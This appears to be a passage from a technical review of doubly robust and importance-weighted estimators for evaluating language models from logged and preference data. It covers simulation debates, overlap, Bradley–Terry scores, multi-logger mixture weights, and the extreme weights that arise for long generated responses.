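| Original | 1.72 | 157 | 3.33 |
| z3 in place of z2 in x4 | 2.67 | 441 | 1.55 |
| Recorded and missing outcomes swapped | 5.16 | 3.40 | 3.14 |
| Original, boosted weights | 1.64 | about 1.5 | about 1.5 |
| Added interaction, boosted weights | 5.00 | about 3.0 | about 3.0 |

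Weighted regression beats ordinary regression in every version except the original. Because weighted regression is also doubly robust, the table is much stronger evidence against the standard formula than against double robustness in general.

Robins and colleagues favor estimators that cannot leave the range of the data. If the outcome were a yes-or-no label, a weight of 17,000 in a sample of 1,000 could give an estimated rate above 17, although a rate cannot exceed 1. Some estimators avoid this by taking a weighted average of observed labels, with weights that add up to one, and others by averaging predictions that stay between 0 and 1. In their rerun of the original simulation, doubly robust estimators of these two kinds had RMSEs between 2.8 and 3.8, compared with 84 for the standard doubly robust estimator and 1.7 for regression.

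In a technical sense, regression also did not beat every doubly robust estimator. Robins and colleagues show that ordinary regression is itself doubly robust if the weight model makes the inverse probability a linear function of the predictors. Least squares makes the residuals sum to zero when multiplied by any predictor, so a correction that uses these weights is always zero. They acknowledge that analysts would rarely use that weight model, since it can give probabilities above 1.

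### Repairing the regression instead

In *Rejoinder*, Kang and Schafer (2007) reply that a careful analyst would have noticed where the regression was failing. They plotted its errors against the estimated log-odds of having a recorded outcome. In both Tan's version and the swapped version by Robins and colleagues, the plots showed a clear curve, so the predictions were biased for people with certain probabilities of having a recorded outcome. Adding four terms to the regression to follow this curve reduced its RMSE from 2.67 to 1.27 in Tan's version, matching Tan's estimators, and from 5.16 to 2.77 in the swapped version, lower than all five doubly robust estimators.

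Kang and Schafer consider the comparison with boosted weights unfair because it allowed a flexible weight model but kept the outcome model rigid. They found that adding the missing interaction to the regression removed nearly all of its bias. Ridgeway and McCaffrey had anticipated this answer. They argued that an analyst who tries several outcome models can see how each one changes the result and may, even unintentionally, choose the one whose result they prefer, whereas the analyst can tune the weights before looking at any outcomes. A developer who adjusts a judge after seeing the new model's estimated win rate runs the same risk.

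The repaired regression also needs a model of the probabilities, because the analyst has to know where to look for errors. The dispute is therefore more about whether to multiply prediction errors by inverse probabilities than about whether to model both parts. Tsiatis and Davidian (2007), in *Comment*, suggest multiplying only where it is safe. They would use the regression's predictions for people whose estimated probability is below some small threshold, and the doubly robust formula for everyone else. Kang and Schafer like the idea and suggest a gradual transition in place of a sharp threshold.

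Tan gives a reason to keep the weights even when they perform badly. Regression extrapolates into regions with few recorded outcomes, where the usual checks cannot detect its errors. Large weights and large standard errors reveal this lack of information. This is an advantage only when the sample contains some of the heavily weighted records.

### What each side conceded

Kang and Schafer say that they would not recommend regression for routine, uncritical use and that doubly robust estimates work well in many situations. They also deny that their regression was nearly correct. The regression predicted too low in the middle of the range and too high at the extremes, and these errors largely cancelled. The remaining error averaged 1.68 among people with missing outcomes. Those people are half the sample, so the bias is −0.84. The pattern of errors was similar for people with recorded outcomes,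 so weighting had little to correct.

Robins and colleagues had raised the possibility that Kang and Schafer cherry-picked their example. Kang and Schafer answer that they set their criteria in advance, guided by a study of dieting and body mass among adolescent girls, and kept the one example that met them all. They say they had expected doubly robust estimates to perform best, but did not look for an example more favorable to those estimates because that would have been cherry-picking. This is a good defence of their motives, but they still have only one example.

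Robins and colleagues concede that Bang and Robins did not repeat the earlier warning about variable weights when they recommended routine use of doubly robust estimators in 2005, and that repeating it might have avoided a misunderstanding. They also recount that Marshall Joffe once asked them whether weighted regression had any advantage over the version with the inverse probability as a predictor, that they told him it probably had none, and that he never published the idea. They now expect that no single method will perform best in every case when both models are wrong. If the weights are highly variable, they advise analysts either not to estimate the overall mean or to report how much the estimate changes across many outcome and weight models.

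The other commenters take positions in between. Tan accepts that the theory does not guarantee an improvement over regression when both models are wrong, but adds that two misspecified models are not "necessarily worse than one." Tsiatis and Davidian attribute the poor results to the small estimated probabilities and note that an example in which regression fails would be just as easy to construct. They agree with Kang and Schafer that simulations cannot give broadly applicable conclusions.

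### How overlap changes the ranking

Earlier simulations suggested that the performance of doubly robust estimators depends largely on overlap. In Bang and Robins's first example, the estimated probabilities stayed between about 0.25 and 0.5 in large samples, and their estimator did not break down. Kang and Schafer mention a clinical trial analysis in which the smallest probabilities were 0.14 and 0.07, and a doubly robust method did slightly better than one based on predictions.

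Yang, Thomas and Li (2026), in *Demystify Doubly-Robust Estimation*, varied the overlap. They simulated 10,000 studies of 500 people each, in which a treatment raises everyone's outcome by 1. Six characteristics affect both the outcome and the probability of treatment. To create poor overlap, they tripled the strength of the characteristics' effect on treatment. When about 40% of people receive the treatment, this raises the share of people whose probability of treatment is below 0.05 or above 0.95 from 0% to 36%. When about 10% receive it, the share rises from 36% to 68%. A wrong model uses the square of one characteristic instead of the characteristic itself.

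These are the RMSEs when about 40% of people receive the treatment:

| Which model is wrong | Overlap | Direct | Weighted | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | good | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Weight model | good | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Outcome model | good | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Both | good | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Neither | poor | 0.14 | 1.04 | 0.47 |
| Weight model | poor | 0.14 | 1.22 | 0.24 |
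| Outcome model | poor | 1.09 | 1.04 | 2.11 |
| Both | poor | 1.09 | 1.22 | 1.07 |

With good overlap, the doubly robust estimate adds almost no error when both models are right, and its error is about a third of the direct estimate's when the outcome model is wrong. When overlap is poor, the outcome model is wrong and the weights are right, its error is about twice that of either the direct estimate or weighting, even though double robustness guarantees consistency in this case. In the hardest setting, where about 10% of people receive the treatment and overlap is poor, its RMSE rises to 4.06, compared with 1.13 for the direct estimate and 2.00 for weighting. In that setting, it does worse than either method even when both models are right.

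The guarantee still holds, because the bias in the table's case with correct weights is only −0.07. Almost all of the error is variance, caused by correct weights that are very large. When both models are wrong, the RMSE falls to 1.07, but the bias is −0.98. Squaring the characteristic happened to produce less extreme weights than the correct model did. A larger sample would eventually shrink the error in the first case but not in the second, so a lower RMSE at one sample size is a poor reason to prefer the wrong weights.

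Yang and colleagues also found larger errors among people with extreme estimated probabilities than among those in the middle. With correct weights, a wrong outcome model and poor overlap, the average absolute error was 5.08 among people in the top and bottom 5% of estimated probabilities, and 0.16 among those in the middle half. With good overlap, the figures were 0.85 and 0.10.

They conclude that, with poor overlap, the doubly robust estimate is often worse than both alternatives, whichever models are right. Their results do not support this when both models are wrong. In that case, the doubly robust estimate was never worse than both alternatives across the four combinations of overlap and treatment share, and a second type of error in which they left out two characteristics. It was better than the direct estimate in some of these comparisons and worse in others, usually by a small margin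 when overlap was good.

They advise checking overlap first and, if it is poor, estimating the effect for a group with better overlap. One way to do this is *trimming*, which leaves out people with extreme estimated probabilities. When the weights were right but the outcome model was wrong, trimming at 0.05 reduced the RMSE from 2.11 to 0.19. When both models were wrong, it reduced the RMSE only from 1.07 to 0.86, because most of the bias remained.

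These simulations favor trimming because the treatment has the same effect on everyone, so leaving people out does not change the effect being estimated. In real data, it may. Yang and colleagues compared two operations for uterine fibroids in 1,060 patients and estimated a difference in quality of life of 4.93 without trimming and 3.73 after trimming at 0.1. They think the change may reflect different effects in different patients. Similarly, if a developer leaves out responses that the old model rarely writes, the result describes the new model only where it writes like the old one.

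### Which findings are general

Kang and Schafer's finding that no doubly robust estimate beat regression is specific to their simulation. When one covariate was changed, or the recorded and missing outcomes were swapped, some or all of the estimators did beat it. The importance that Yang and colleagues attach to the outcome model also depends partly on their design, in which the wrong weights were less extreme than the right ones. In Kang and Schafer's simulation, the wrong weights were far more extreme than the right ones.

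In both designs, however, the largest errors come from a few records with very large weights and poor predictions. This follows from the formula, so it also applies to language model logs. Exact text probabilities prevent the failure that Kang and Schafer found, where the estimated weights were hundreds of times too large. But correct weights can also be large enough to cause errors. Yang and colleagues found a case where they made the doubly robust estimate worse than both of the simpler ones.

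## Defining the quantity and the weights for preference logs

The estimators above use labels that each describe one response. Many logs instead record which of two responses a person preferred, and that label describes the pair. The same response can beat a weak opponent and lose to a strong one, so a new model has no defined win rate until the developer chooses an opponent. That choice also determines which weights the estimate needs.

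### Naming the opponent

Let q(x, y, c) be the probability that a person prefers response y to a competing response c for prompt x. The opponent is also a policy, ρ, and the new model's win rate against it is

V = E[ q(x, y, c) ], with y from π(· | x) and c from ρ(· | x)

A win rate against a single fixed opponent, such as the model now in the product, is easy to interpret. It stays comparable over time if the opponent's version, system prompt and sampling settings stay the same. With a pool of opponents, the win rate depends on the share of each. A model that beats one opponent 65% of the time and another 45% of the time has a win rate of 55% against an even mix of the two, and 49% if the stronger opponent makes up 80% of the mix. If the pool gets stronger over time, the model's win rate falls even though the model has not changed.

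The developer also has to decide how to count ties and votes that both responses are bad. Suppose 40% of people prefer the new model's response, 30% prefer the opponent's, 20% call it a tie and 10% say that both are bad. By default, *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) counts a tie as half a win for each model and a "both bad" vote as no win for either, which makes the new model's win rate 50%. Counting only outright wins gives 40%, and leaving out the ties and "both bad" votes gives 57%.

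### Bradley–Terry scores

Leaderboards often report a score for each model instead of a win rate. The *Bradley–Terry model* gives model j a score s_j and assumes that

P(j beats k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_j − s_k)))

A model's score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other models on the leaderboard. A difference of about 0.4 corresponds to a 60% win rate. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the differences add, so A should beat C 69% of the time.

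People's preferences may not follow this pattern. Suppose they prefer C to A 60% of the time. Scores fitted to a log that compares only A with B and B with C could match that log perfectly and still be wrong about A and C. When preferences don't follow the pattern, the scores therefore depend on which pairs the log contains. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) lists two conditions for reliable scores: an unbiased choice of comparisons, and a chain of comparisons that links every model to every other.

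*Chatbot Arena* (2024) defines its target as the Bradley–Terry scores that best fit the whole population of comparisons. Even if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, the estimates are approximately normal in large samples, and sandwich standard errors give valid confidence intervals for these best-fitting scores. However, the scores may predict a particular match-up badly.

Developers often care most about how a new version compares with the old one. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, examined 1.8 million votes from the platform and found that votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores predict. Near-copies differ in only a few details, and people compare them on those. If the factor applies to the log-odds, a predicted win rate of 60% becomes about 64%. Correcting for the effect hardly changed the order of the leaderboard,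 so the scores may still rank models well. A developer deciding whether to replace the old model should estimate the new version's win rate against it directly.

### A doubly robust win rate

The simplest case is a log in which the old model's response y always faces a response c from the chosen opponent. Only y comes from the wrong policy. The developer can treat c as part of the context, like the prompt, and use the same estimator as before:

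V̂ = (1/N) Σ q̂(x′, y′, c′) + (1/n) Σ ŵ(x, y) (r − q̂(x, y, c))

Here the outcome model q̂ predicts the probability that y beats c, and r is 1 if y won. The opponent's response needs no weight because it already comes from the right policy.

Training data for language models often have a different form, in which both responses come from the same model. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, built an estimator for such logs. Their opponent is the logging policy itself, so V is the probability that the new model beats the old one, and a new model identical to the old one has a value of 0.5. For each prompt x, the log holds two independent responses y₁ and y₂ from the old model, and r is 1 if the person preferred y₁. The estimate is

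V̂ = (1/n) Σ ½ [ q̂(x, y′, y₁) + q̂(x, y′, y₂) ] + (1/n) Σ ½ [ ŵ(x, y₁) − ŵ(x, y₂) ] [ r − q̂(x, y₁, y₂) ]

where y′ is a fresh response from the new model to the same prompt. In practice, the developer would average the first term over several fresh responses.

The difference between the weights comes from using each record twice, which lowers the variance. The first use treats y₁ as the new model's response and y₂ as the opponent's, so the prediction error r − q̂(x, y₁, y₂) gets the weight of y₁. The second use swaps the roles. The label becomes 1 − r and the prediction becomes 1 − q̂(x, y₁, y₂), so the error changes sign and gets the weight of y₂.

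The earlier example shows the estimator at work. The old model writes 80% brief and 20% detailed responses, the new one 40% and 60%, and the right weights are 0.5 and 3. Suppose people prefer a detailed response to a brief one 70% of the time and have no preference between two of the same kind. The new model's true win rate against the old one is then

0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.44 × 0.5 = 0.58

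If the judge wrongly predicts that detailed responses beat brief ones only 40% of the time, the direct estimate is 0.46. In 32% of the logged pairs, one response is detailed and the other is brief. The weights in these pairs differ by 2.5 and the judge's prediction is off by 0.3, so the correction is 0.32 × ½ × 2.5 × 0.3 = 0.12, which raises the estimate to 0.58. The other 68% of pairs add nothing to the correction because their two weights are equal and cancel, so only 320 of every 1,000 labelled pairs help correct the judge.

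Using each record twice assumes that the judge's predictions for the two orders add up to one. LLM judges can favor the response that comes first. If a judge adds 0.05 to the first response's chance of winning, and the new model's response comes first in the direct estimate, the result is 0.05 too high even with exact weights. Running the judge on both orders and averaging the new model's predicted chances of winning removes this bias. A label such as "both are bad" also needs care if it counts as a loss for each side, because the swapped label is then not 1 − r.

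Xu and colleagues prove that this estimator is also doubly robust, assuming no weight exceeds a fixed limit. If the old model's probabilities are unknown, Xu and colleagues estimate them by fine-tuning a language model on the logged responses.

### Ranked lists

Bhargava and colleagues had earlier worked out a doubly robust estimator for ranked lists. In their setting, a model produces a list of K responses to a prompt and a person puts them in order of preference. The label is 1 if the person's favorite is the response that the model put first. The estimator has the usual form, except that the weight is a ratio of probabilities for the whole list:

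π(y₁, …, y_K | x) / π0(y₁, …, y_K | x)

The model draws responses one at a time without repeats, so the probability of a two-response list is π(y₁) × π(y₂) / (1 − π(y₁)).

All K responses come from the same policy, so the value measures how well a model's own ordering agrees with people's, not its win rate against a rival. In Bhargava and colleagues' preference model, improving every response by the same amount would not change the value.

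They also found a way to make the weights vary less. If a person's favorite depends on which responses are in the list but not on their order, the estimator can use the probability of the set instead of the probability of the ordered list. In the example with brief and detailed responses, suppose these are the only two possible responses and each list contains both. The list that starts with the brief one has a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and the list that starts with the detailed one has a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3. Both models always produce the same set, so its weight is 1. The label also changes from 0 or 1 to the new model's probability of putting the person's favorite first, which is 0.4 if the favorite is the brief response and 0.6 if it is the detailed one.

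The gain is largest when the list covers most of the possible responses. A language model can write too many responses to list, so Bhargava and colleagues restrict each prompt to a fixed set of candidates and rescale their probabilities to add up to one.

### When both sides change

Sometimes neither side of the logged pairs is the one the developer needs. A log might compare last year's model with last year's competitor, while the developer wants to compare this year's versions of both. Each side then needs its own weight, and the weight of the pair is their product:

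w(x, y, c) = [ π(y | x) / π0(y | x) ] × [ ρ(c | x) / ρ0(c | x) ]

where ρ0 is the policy that wrote the logged competitor's responses.

With exact weights, the effective sample size is about n/E[w²]. If the two weights are independent, the average of their squared product is the product of their average squares, so the fractions of the sample they preserve also multiply. If each weight alone would reduce the effective sample size to 10% of n, together they would reduce it to 1%, or about 100 for a log of 10,000 comparisons.

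The two sides' weights may also be large on the same prompts, which lowers the pair's fraction further. Suppose that on half the prompts neither model has changed, so the weights are 1, and on the other half each side's squared weight averages 19. Each side's squared weight then averages 10 over all prompts, so each side's fraction is 10%. The squared product averages 1 on the first half and 361 on the second, or 181 overall, so the pair's fraction is only 0.55%.

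Choosing an opponent that already appears in the log avoids this loss. If the developer needs a newer opponent, the labels on the old pairs will probably provide little information about it.

### Logs from several models

A log usually spans several models. One option is to weight each response by the probability under the model that wrote it. The alternative is to compare the target policy with the whole log, using the *mixture weight*

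w(x, y) = π(y | x) / Σ (n_k/n) π_k(y | x)

where model k wrote n_k of the n responses. The pooled log contains each response about as often as this mixture would produce it, so the weight is right whichever model wrote the response.

Take a response that the target policy writes with probability 0.5, model A with probability 0.5 and model B with probability 0.01. Its weight is 1 in A's log and 50 in B's. If the logs are of equal size, the mixture probability is 0.255 and the mixture weight is 1.96 in both. With 1,000 records from each model, the log would contain about 510 copies of the response:

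| | Weight per logger | Mixture weight |
|---|---|---|
| 500 copies from A | 1 | 1.96 |
| 10 copies from B | 50 | 1.96 |
| Total weight | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Effective sample size | 39 | 510 |

With separate weights, the ten copies from B make up half of the total, although they have the same text as the 500 from A.

Agarwal, Basu and colleagues (2017), in *Effective Evaluation Using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers*, prove that the importance-weighted estimate never has a higher variance with the mixture weight than with one weight per logger. They also give an example with one record from each of two loggers, one similar to the target policy and one very different. The variance is 64.27 with separate weights. The mixture weight reduces it to about 12.4, but using only the similar logger's record reduces it further, to 4.27.

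Another approach is to make an estimate from each log and give the more precise estimates more weight. Agarwal and colleagues found that whether this beats the mixture weight depends on the problem. For doubly robust estimates, Kallus, Saito and Uehara (2020) showed in *Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Logging Policies* that the mixture weight gives the lowest possible large-sample variance when the logging probabilities are known and the outcome model approaches the truth as the data grow. In Agarwal and colleagues' example, a perfect outcome model would reduce the variance to zero, so including the dissimilar logger's data would not increase it.

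A fixed and imperfect judge does not meet that condition. *Variational Approach to Optimal IPS Estimator for Multi-logger Off-Policy Evaluation* (Huh and Seo, 2026) adds a correction for this case. The ratio of model k's probability to the mixture probability has an expected value of 1 over the pooled log. If it averages 1.1 in a particular log, that log contains, by chance, too many of the responses that model k favors, and the estimator can adjust for the excess without a better judge. In the paper's experiments, the doubly robust version often had a lower error than the estimator from Kallus and colleagues. The two have the same large-sample variance when the outcome model is consistent.

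The mixture weight also relaxes the overlap requirement, because only the mixture has to cover the target policy's responses. If A never writes tables and B does, the pooled log can still support an estimate for a new model that writes them.

These benefits require the developer to score every response under every logging model. For 2,000 responses from five models, that takes 10,000 scoring runs instead of 2,000. Agarwal and colleagues call it a very mild assumption that the developer can do this, because companies can store the code of their own old systems. The assumption is much stronger for language models that their provider has withdrawn or offers only through an interface that returns text without probabilities. If the developer records only each response's probability under the model that produced it, they can later compute the separate weights but not the mixture weight.

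### Unrecorded model versions

Sometimes the log does not show which version of a model wrote each response. The developer can compute the mixture weight without this information, and Kallus and colleagues prove that having it would not lower the best achievable variance. But the developer needs to know each version's share of the log and be able to run every version.

Mixture weights will be wrong if they are computed from the wrong share of the log for each model. In the example above, if A generated 90% of the log, the correct mixture weight is 0.5/0.451 = 1.11. A developer who assumed equal shares would use 1.96, which is 77% too high.

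The formula also assumes that every version received the same kinds of prompts. If one version answered mostly coding questions, its share has to vary with the type of prompt. If a provider changed a model without renaming it, the developer may not know that there were several versions. They would then have to estimate the logging probabilities from the responses, and would rely more on the judge.

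### Which pairs received a label

Two probabilities determine what ends up in a preference log, and an estimate can use a correct value for one and an incorrect value for the other. The *response probability* π0(y | x) is the probability that a logged model writes response y to prompt x. The *selection probability* is the probability that the platform shows a particular pair of models for a prompt and that someone labels the pair.

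Suppose a model beats its competitor on 70% of coding prompts and 40% of other prompts, and half of all prompts are coding prompts. Its true win rate is 55%. If the platform collects a vote on this pair for 10% of the coding prompts but only 2% of the others, the raw win rate in the log is 65%. Dividing each vote by its selection probability gives coding votes a weight of 10 and other votes a weight of 50, which brings the weighted average back to 55%. This calculation doesn't need text probabilities, because both models wrote the responses being compared.

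Frauen and colleagues combine these weights with a preference model, which predicts how often model j beats model k on a given prompt. They estimate an average win rate by averaging the predictions over all prompts and opponents. To correct this average, they add the prediction errors on the labelled pairs, each divided by the pair's selection probability. The preference model can use an LLM judge's verdict as an input, and training determines how much the predictions depend on it. In 100 simulated data sets of 1,000 prompts, the 95% intervals contained the true value 94% of the time with the correction and 17% of the time without it.

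For average win rates, this estimate is doubly robust, meaning either the preference model or the selection probabilities can be wrong, but not both. A platform knows the selection probabilities exactly if it picks pairs at random by its own rule and gets a vote on every pair it shows.

The same does not hold for Bradley–Terry scores. Frauen and colleagues' bound on the bias contains the squared error of the preference model as well as the product of the two models' errors. The squared error matters because log-odds are not a linear function of win rates. Suppose the true win rate is 0.8, with log-odds of 1.39, and the model predicts 0.5, with log-odds of 0. The correction multiplies the error of 0.3 by the slope at the prediction, which is 4, so the estimated log-odds are 1.2. If the model predicted 0.2, the estimate would be 2.36. Exact selection probabilities do not reduce either error,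 so Bradley–Terry scores need a reasonably accurate preference model.

The framework requires every pair of models to have some chance of being selected on every prompt. A model with no comparisons has a selection probability of zero, so computing its weight would mean dividing by zero. A judge could still predict its win rate, but there would be no labels to correct the prediction. Response weights can be used for a new model because it may write some of the same texts as the old ones. Frauen and colleagues' preference model averages over everything a model might write, so it cannot use this overlap. Their method therefore suits a developer who has votes on every model but far more on some pairs than on others.

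When a new model's responses are missing and the platform labelled only some of the old ones, the estimate must correct for both. The weight is then the response weight divided by the selection probability, and it varies more than either part alone.

### Selected prompts and voluntary voters

V is an average over prompts, so it depends on the mix of prompts. In the example above, the model's win rate was 55% with equal numbers of coding and other prompts. In a product where only 20% of prompts concern coding, it would be 46%. The developer can average the judge's predictions over prompts from the product, but the correction uses prompts from the log, so each correction term needs a further weight: the frequency of its prompt type in the product divided by that type's frequency in the log. This weighting fails for types missing from the log, as when the platform has removed prompts that its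 filter flagged as dangerous.

Voluntary voting is harder to correct because the decision to vote can depend on the preference itself. Suppose people are evenly split between two models, but 30% of those who prefer A's response vote and only 10% of those who prefer B's do. A then wins 75% of the logged votes. If these rates hold on every prompt, weighting by the exact overall voting rate of 20% still gives 75%. A preference model fitted to the votes also predicts 75%, so the weighting and the model, the two parts of the doubly robust estimate, have the same error.

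Frauen and colleagues assume that, for a given prompt, whether someone votes does not depend on their preference. They acknowledge that their method cannot remove the bias if this assumption fails, and suggest calculating bounds instead. In this example, 15% of people voted for A, 5% voted for B and 80% did not vote. A's true win rate could be anywhere from 15%, if all the non-voters prefer B, to 95%, if they all prefer A. To narrow that range, the developer has to learn something about the non-voters, for example by asking a random sample of them.

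## Why both parts tend to be wrong for generated text

Each record in the medical studies involves one choice, such as which of two operations a patient had, but a language model's response involves hundreds, one for each token. The response's importance weight is the product of the probability ratios for all these tokens, so small differences between two models can make the weight extreme.

### How small differences multiply

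Let a token's *log-ratio* be the natural logarithm of its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. The logarithm of the weight is the sum of these log-ratios. Suppose a response has 200 tokens whose log-ratios are independent, with standard deviation s. At s = 0.1, the two models' probabilities for a token typically differ by about 10%. The log-weight then has a variance of σ² = 200s² and is roughly normal, as sums of many small terms usually are. Exact weights average 1 over the old model's responses, and for a normal log-weight this requires a mean of −σ²/2. Two results follow:

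median weight = exp(−σ²/2)

effective sample size ÷ n ≈ 1/E₀[w²] = exp(−σ²)

At s = 0.1, the median weight is 0.37 and the effective sample size is 13.5% of the log. At s = 0.2, the median weight falls to 0.018 and the effective sample size to 0.034% of the log. Making the responses four times as long has the same effect as doubling s. The last column of the table gives the average weight in a typical log of 1,000 records. This average should be 1.

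| Tokens | s | Median weight | Effective sample size ÷ n | Typical average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 1.0 |
| 200 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.135 | 1.0 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 0.018 | 0.00034 | 0.8 |
| 800 | 0.2 | 0.0000001 | about 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.01 |

For a log of 1,000 responses of 200 tokens at s = 0.2, the formula gives an effective sample size of 0.3. The sample version, (Σw)²/Σw², is always at least 1, and in a typical log of this kind it would be about 15. They differ because most of the variance comes from weights of around 160,000, and fewer than one response in 100 million has a weight that large. A developer will almost never see one, so the log makes the weights look less variable than they are.

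Responses also vary in length, and the long ones account for most of the variance. If half the prompts get 100-token responses and half get 300-token responses, the effective fraction at s = 0.2 is 0.0012%, compared with 0.034% when every response has 200 tokens.

Reinforcement learning for language models uses the same weights and has the same problem. *VESPO* (2026) notes that the variance grows exponentially with the length of the response, which makes plain weighting of whole responses impractical. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) adds that a few samples may dominate each training update. Short outputs are much easier, as the first row of the table shows. Landesberg and Narayan therefore think that weighting may still work for short answers, choices between tools and new models that are nearly copies of the old one.

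### How far apart real models are

Whether s = 0.2 is realistic depends on how much the models differ. This is commonly measured by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average log-weight over the new model's responses, which equals σ²/2 in the normal approximation. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) showed in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that, in a fairly general setting, a sample of about exp(divergence) is both necessary and sufficient for an accurate weighted estimate. At s = 0.2, that is about 55 records for 200-token responses and 8.9 million for 800-token responses.

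*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) estimated the divergence between many pairs of public models in bits per byte of text. If a token is about four bytes long, s = 0.2 corresponds to 0.007 bits per byte. Even versions of the same model saved 1,000 steps apart late in pretraining differed by more, 0.01 to 0.05. The median divergence was 0.40 between a model and its fine-tuned version, 0.95 between random models of the same type and 2.2 between random models of any type.

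These figures may be too high for model responses. Kishino and colleagues scored 10,000 passages from a public text collection, which the models had not written. They also estimated the divergence from the variance of the log-ratios, an approximation that holds for similar models. But s = 0.2 would describe a typical case only if the figure for fine-tuning were more than 50 times too high.

The log-probabilities of responses can also differ greatly between models. Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, scored the same responses under two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The average log-probability of a response was −125.7 under the version trained on example responses and −149.7 under the version trained further on preferences. If the first version had generated the responses in a log like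 this, a typical weight for the second would be exp(−24), or about 4 × 10⁻¹¹.

Even a short training run can make two models assign very different probabilities to the same text. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles, using responses written by the model as it was before this training. After 11 training steps, the average log-ratio was already −0.15 per token, or −30 over 200 tokens. The normal approximation predicts an effective sample size of 74% for single-token weights at that point, but the measured value had fallen below 50% because a few tokens had very large ratios.

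### When the correction disappears

If nearly all the weights in a log are tiny, the correction that the doubly robust estimate adds to the judge's predictions is tiny too. Suppose the judge's predictions are 0.10 too low for every 800-token response in the table. The correction should be 0.10, but with an average weight of 0.01 it is 0.001, so the doubly robust estimate is practically the same as the direct one.

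Nothing in the result shows this. The usual standard error depends on the spread of the weighted errors, which are all close to zero, so the estimate looks precise. The estimator is still unbiased, because about one log in 40 contains a response with a weight above 1,000. In a log of 1,000 records, that response alone moves the estimate by more than the judge's error on it. For example, if the judge predicted 0.5 and the label is 1, the estimated win rate rises by more than 0.5.

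Xiang and colleagues state this as a proposition. Let w̄ be the average weight in the log, and suppose that

- w̄ is at most a, with probability at least 1 − d
- the direct estimate is off by at least b, with probability at least 1 − d
- the judge's predictions are too low on every response, by at least c and at most C

Then, with probability at least 1 − 2d,

error of the doubly robust estimate ≥ b − C a

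No prediction is off by more than C, so the correction cannot exceed C times the average weight. If that average is small, the correction cannot remove much of the direct estimate's error.

The second half of the proposition concerns the rare logs. The average weight has an expected value of 1, so if it is usually far below 1 it must occasionally be far above. With a fixed judge and fresh responses drawn independently of the log, the variance of the estimate is at least

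c² (1 − a)²/d − C²

In the example with 800 tokens, the average weight is below about 0.15 in nine logs out of ten. With a = 0.15, d = 0.1 and judge errors of exactly 0.10, the doubly robust estimate keeps at least 0.085 of that error in those logs, ignoring label noise. In the remaining tenth of logs, the correction averages more than 0.8. Its standard deviation over all logs is at least 0.25, two and a half times the error it was meant to remove.

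Xiang and colleagues checked the proposition on simulated data with exact weights, using 1,000 labelled records and 200 repetitions. They moved the new policy further and further from the old one. The judge's scores did not depend on the response, so the judge's error grew as the policies moved apart.

| Shift | Error of the judge alone, at least (95% of runs) | Doubly robust, mean absolute error | Standard deviation of that error | Guaranteed minimum error |
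|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.97 | 0.96 | 1.19 | none |
| 2 | 5.96 | 6.42 | 16.30 | none |
| 3 | 7.95 | 8.23 | 5.11 | 5.03 |
| 4 | 9.85 | 9.88 | 0.02 | 9.84 |
| 5 | 11.42 | 11.45 | 0.02 | 11.42 |

At the smallest shift, where the proposition guarantees nothing, the correction removed most of the judge's error. At a shift of 2, the estimate was very unstable. At 4 and 5 it was stable again, but only because the correction had vanished and left the judge's error intact. Low variance between repetitions can therefore mean either that the weights are very good or that they are useless.

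Dividing by the sum of the weights forces the average weight to be 1, which keeps the correction from vanishing. But the correction then depends on very few records. In a typical log of the 800-token responses, a single record would have more than half the total weight.

### How the weights come out wrong

All of this assumes exact importance weights, but developers often have to reconstruct the old model's probabilities by scoring its stored responses, and the results can differ from the probabilities that produced the text.

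One cause is that inference engines, which generate text quickly, and training engines, which also compute the updates to a model, can assign different probabilities to the same token under the same model. They add up numbers in different orders and at different levels of precision, and computers round at each step. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) traces this for one sentence from an 8-billion-parameter model. The probabilities nearly agreed for most words, but at one position the inference engine generated the word "that", while the training engine gave a probability of 56% to a colon followed by a line break. In batches of text from a smaller model, the largest differences in log-probability came close to 1.0, which means the two probabilities for a single token differed by a factor of about 2.7.

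Providers often *quantise* a model, storing its numbers at lower precision to save memory and time. Li and colleagues found that this changed the log-probabilities by about 0.02 per token, which added up to 8.9 on long responses. A developer who scored such responses with the unquantised model would get weights wrong by a factor of about 7,000.

The differences are larger still in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks. A rounding error can change which subnetworks the model uses. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that the differences between engines stayed close to zero in an ordinary model but were occasionally large in a mixture-of-experts model. When Landesberg and Narayan scored an identical copy of the logging model, the combined effect of such errors made the weights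 far from equal.

Developers who run both models themselves can avoid most of these errors. Li and colleagues measured a discrepancy below 0.001 per token without quantisation. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* describes an inference engine whose probabilities match the training engine's exactly, but which runs more slowly. The simplest protection is to save the inference engine's probabilities when the model writes the response, because weighting requires those probabilities, as *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) notes.

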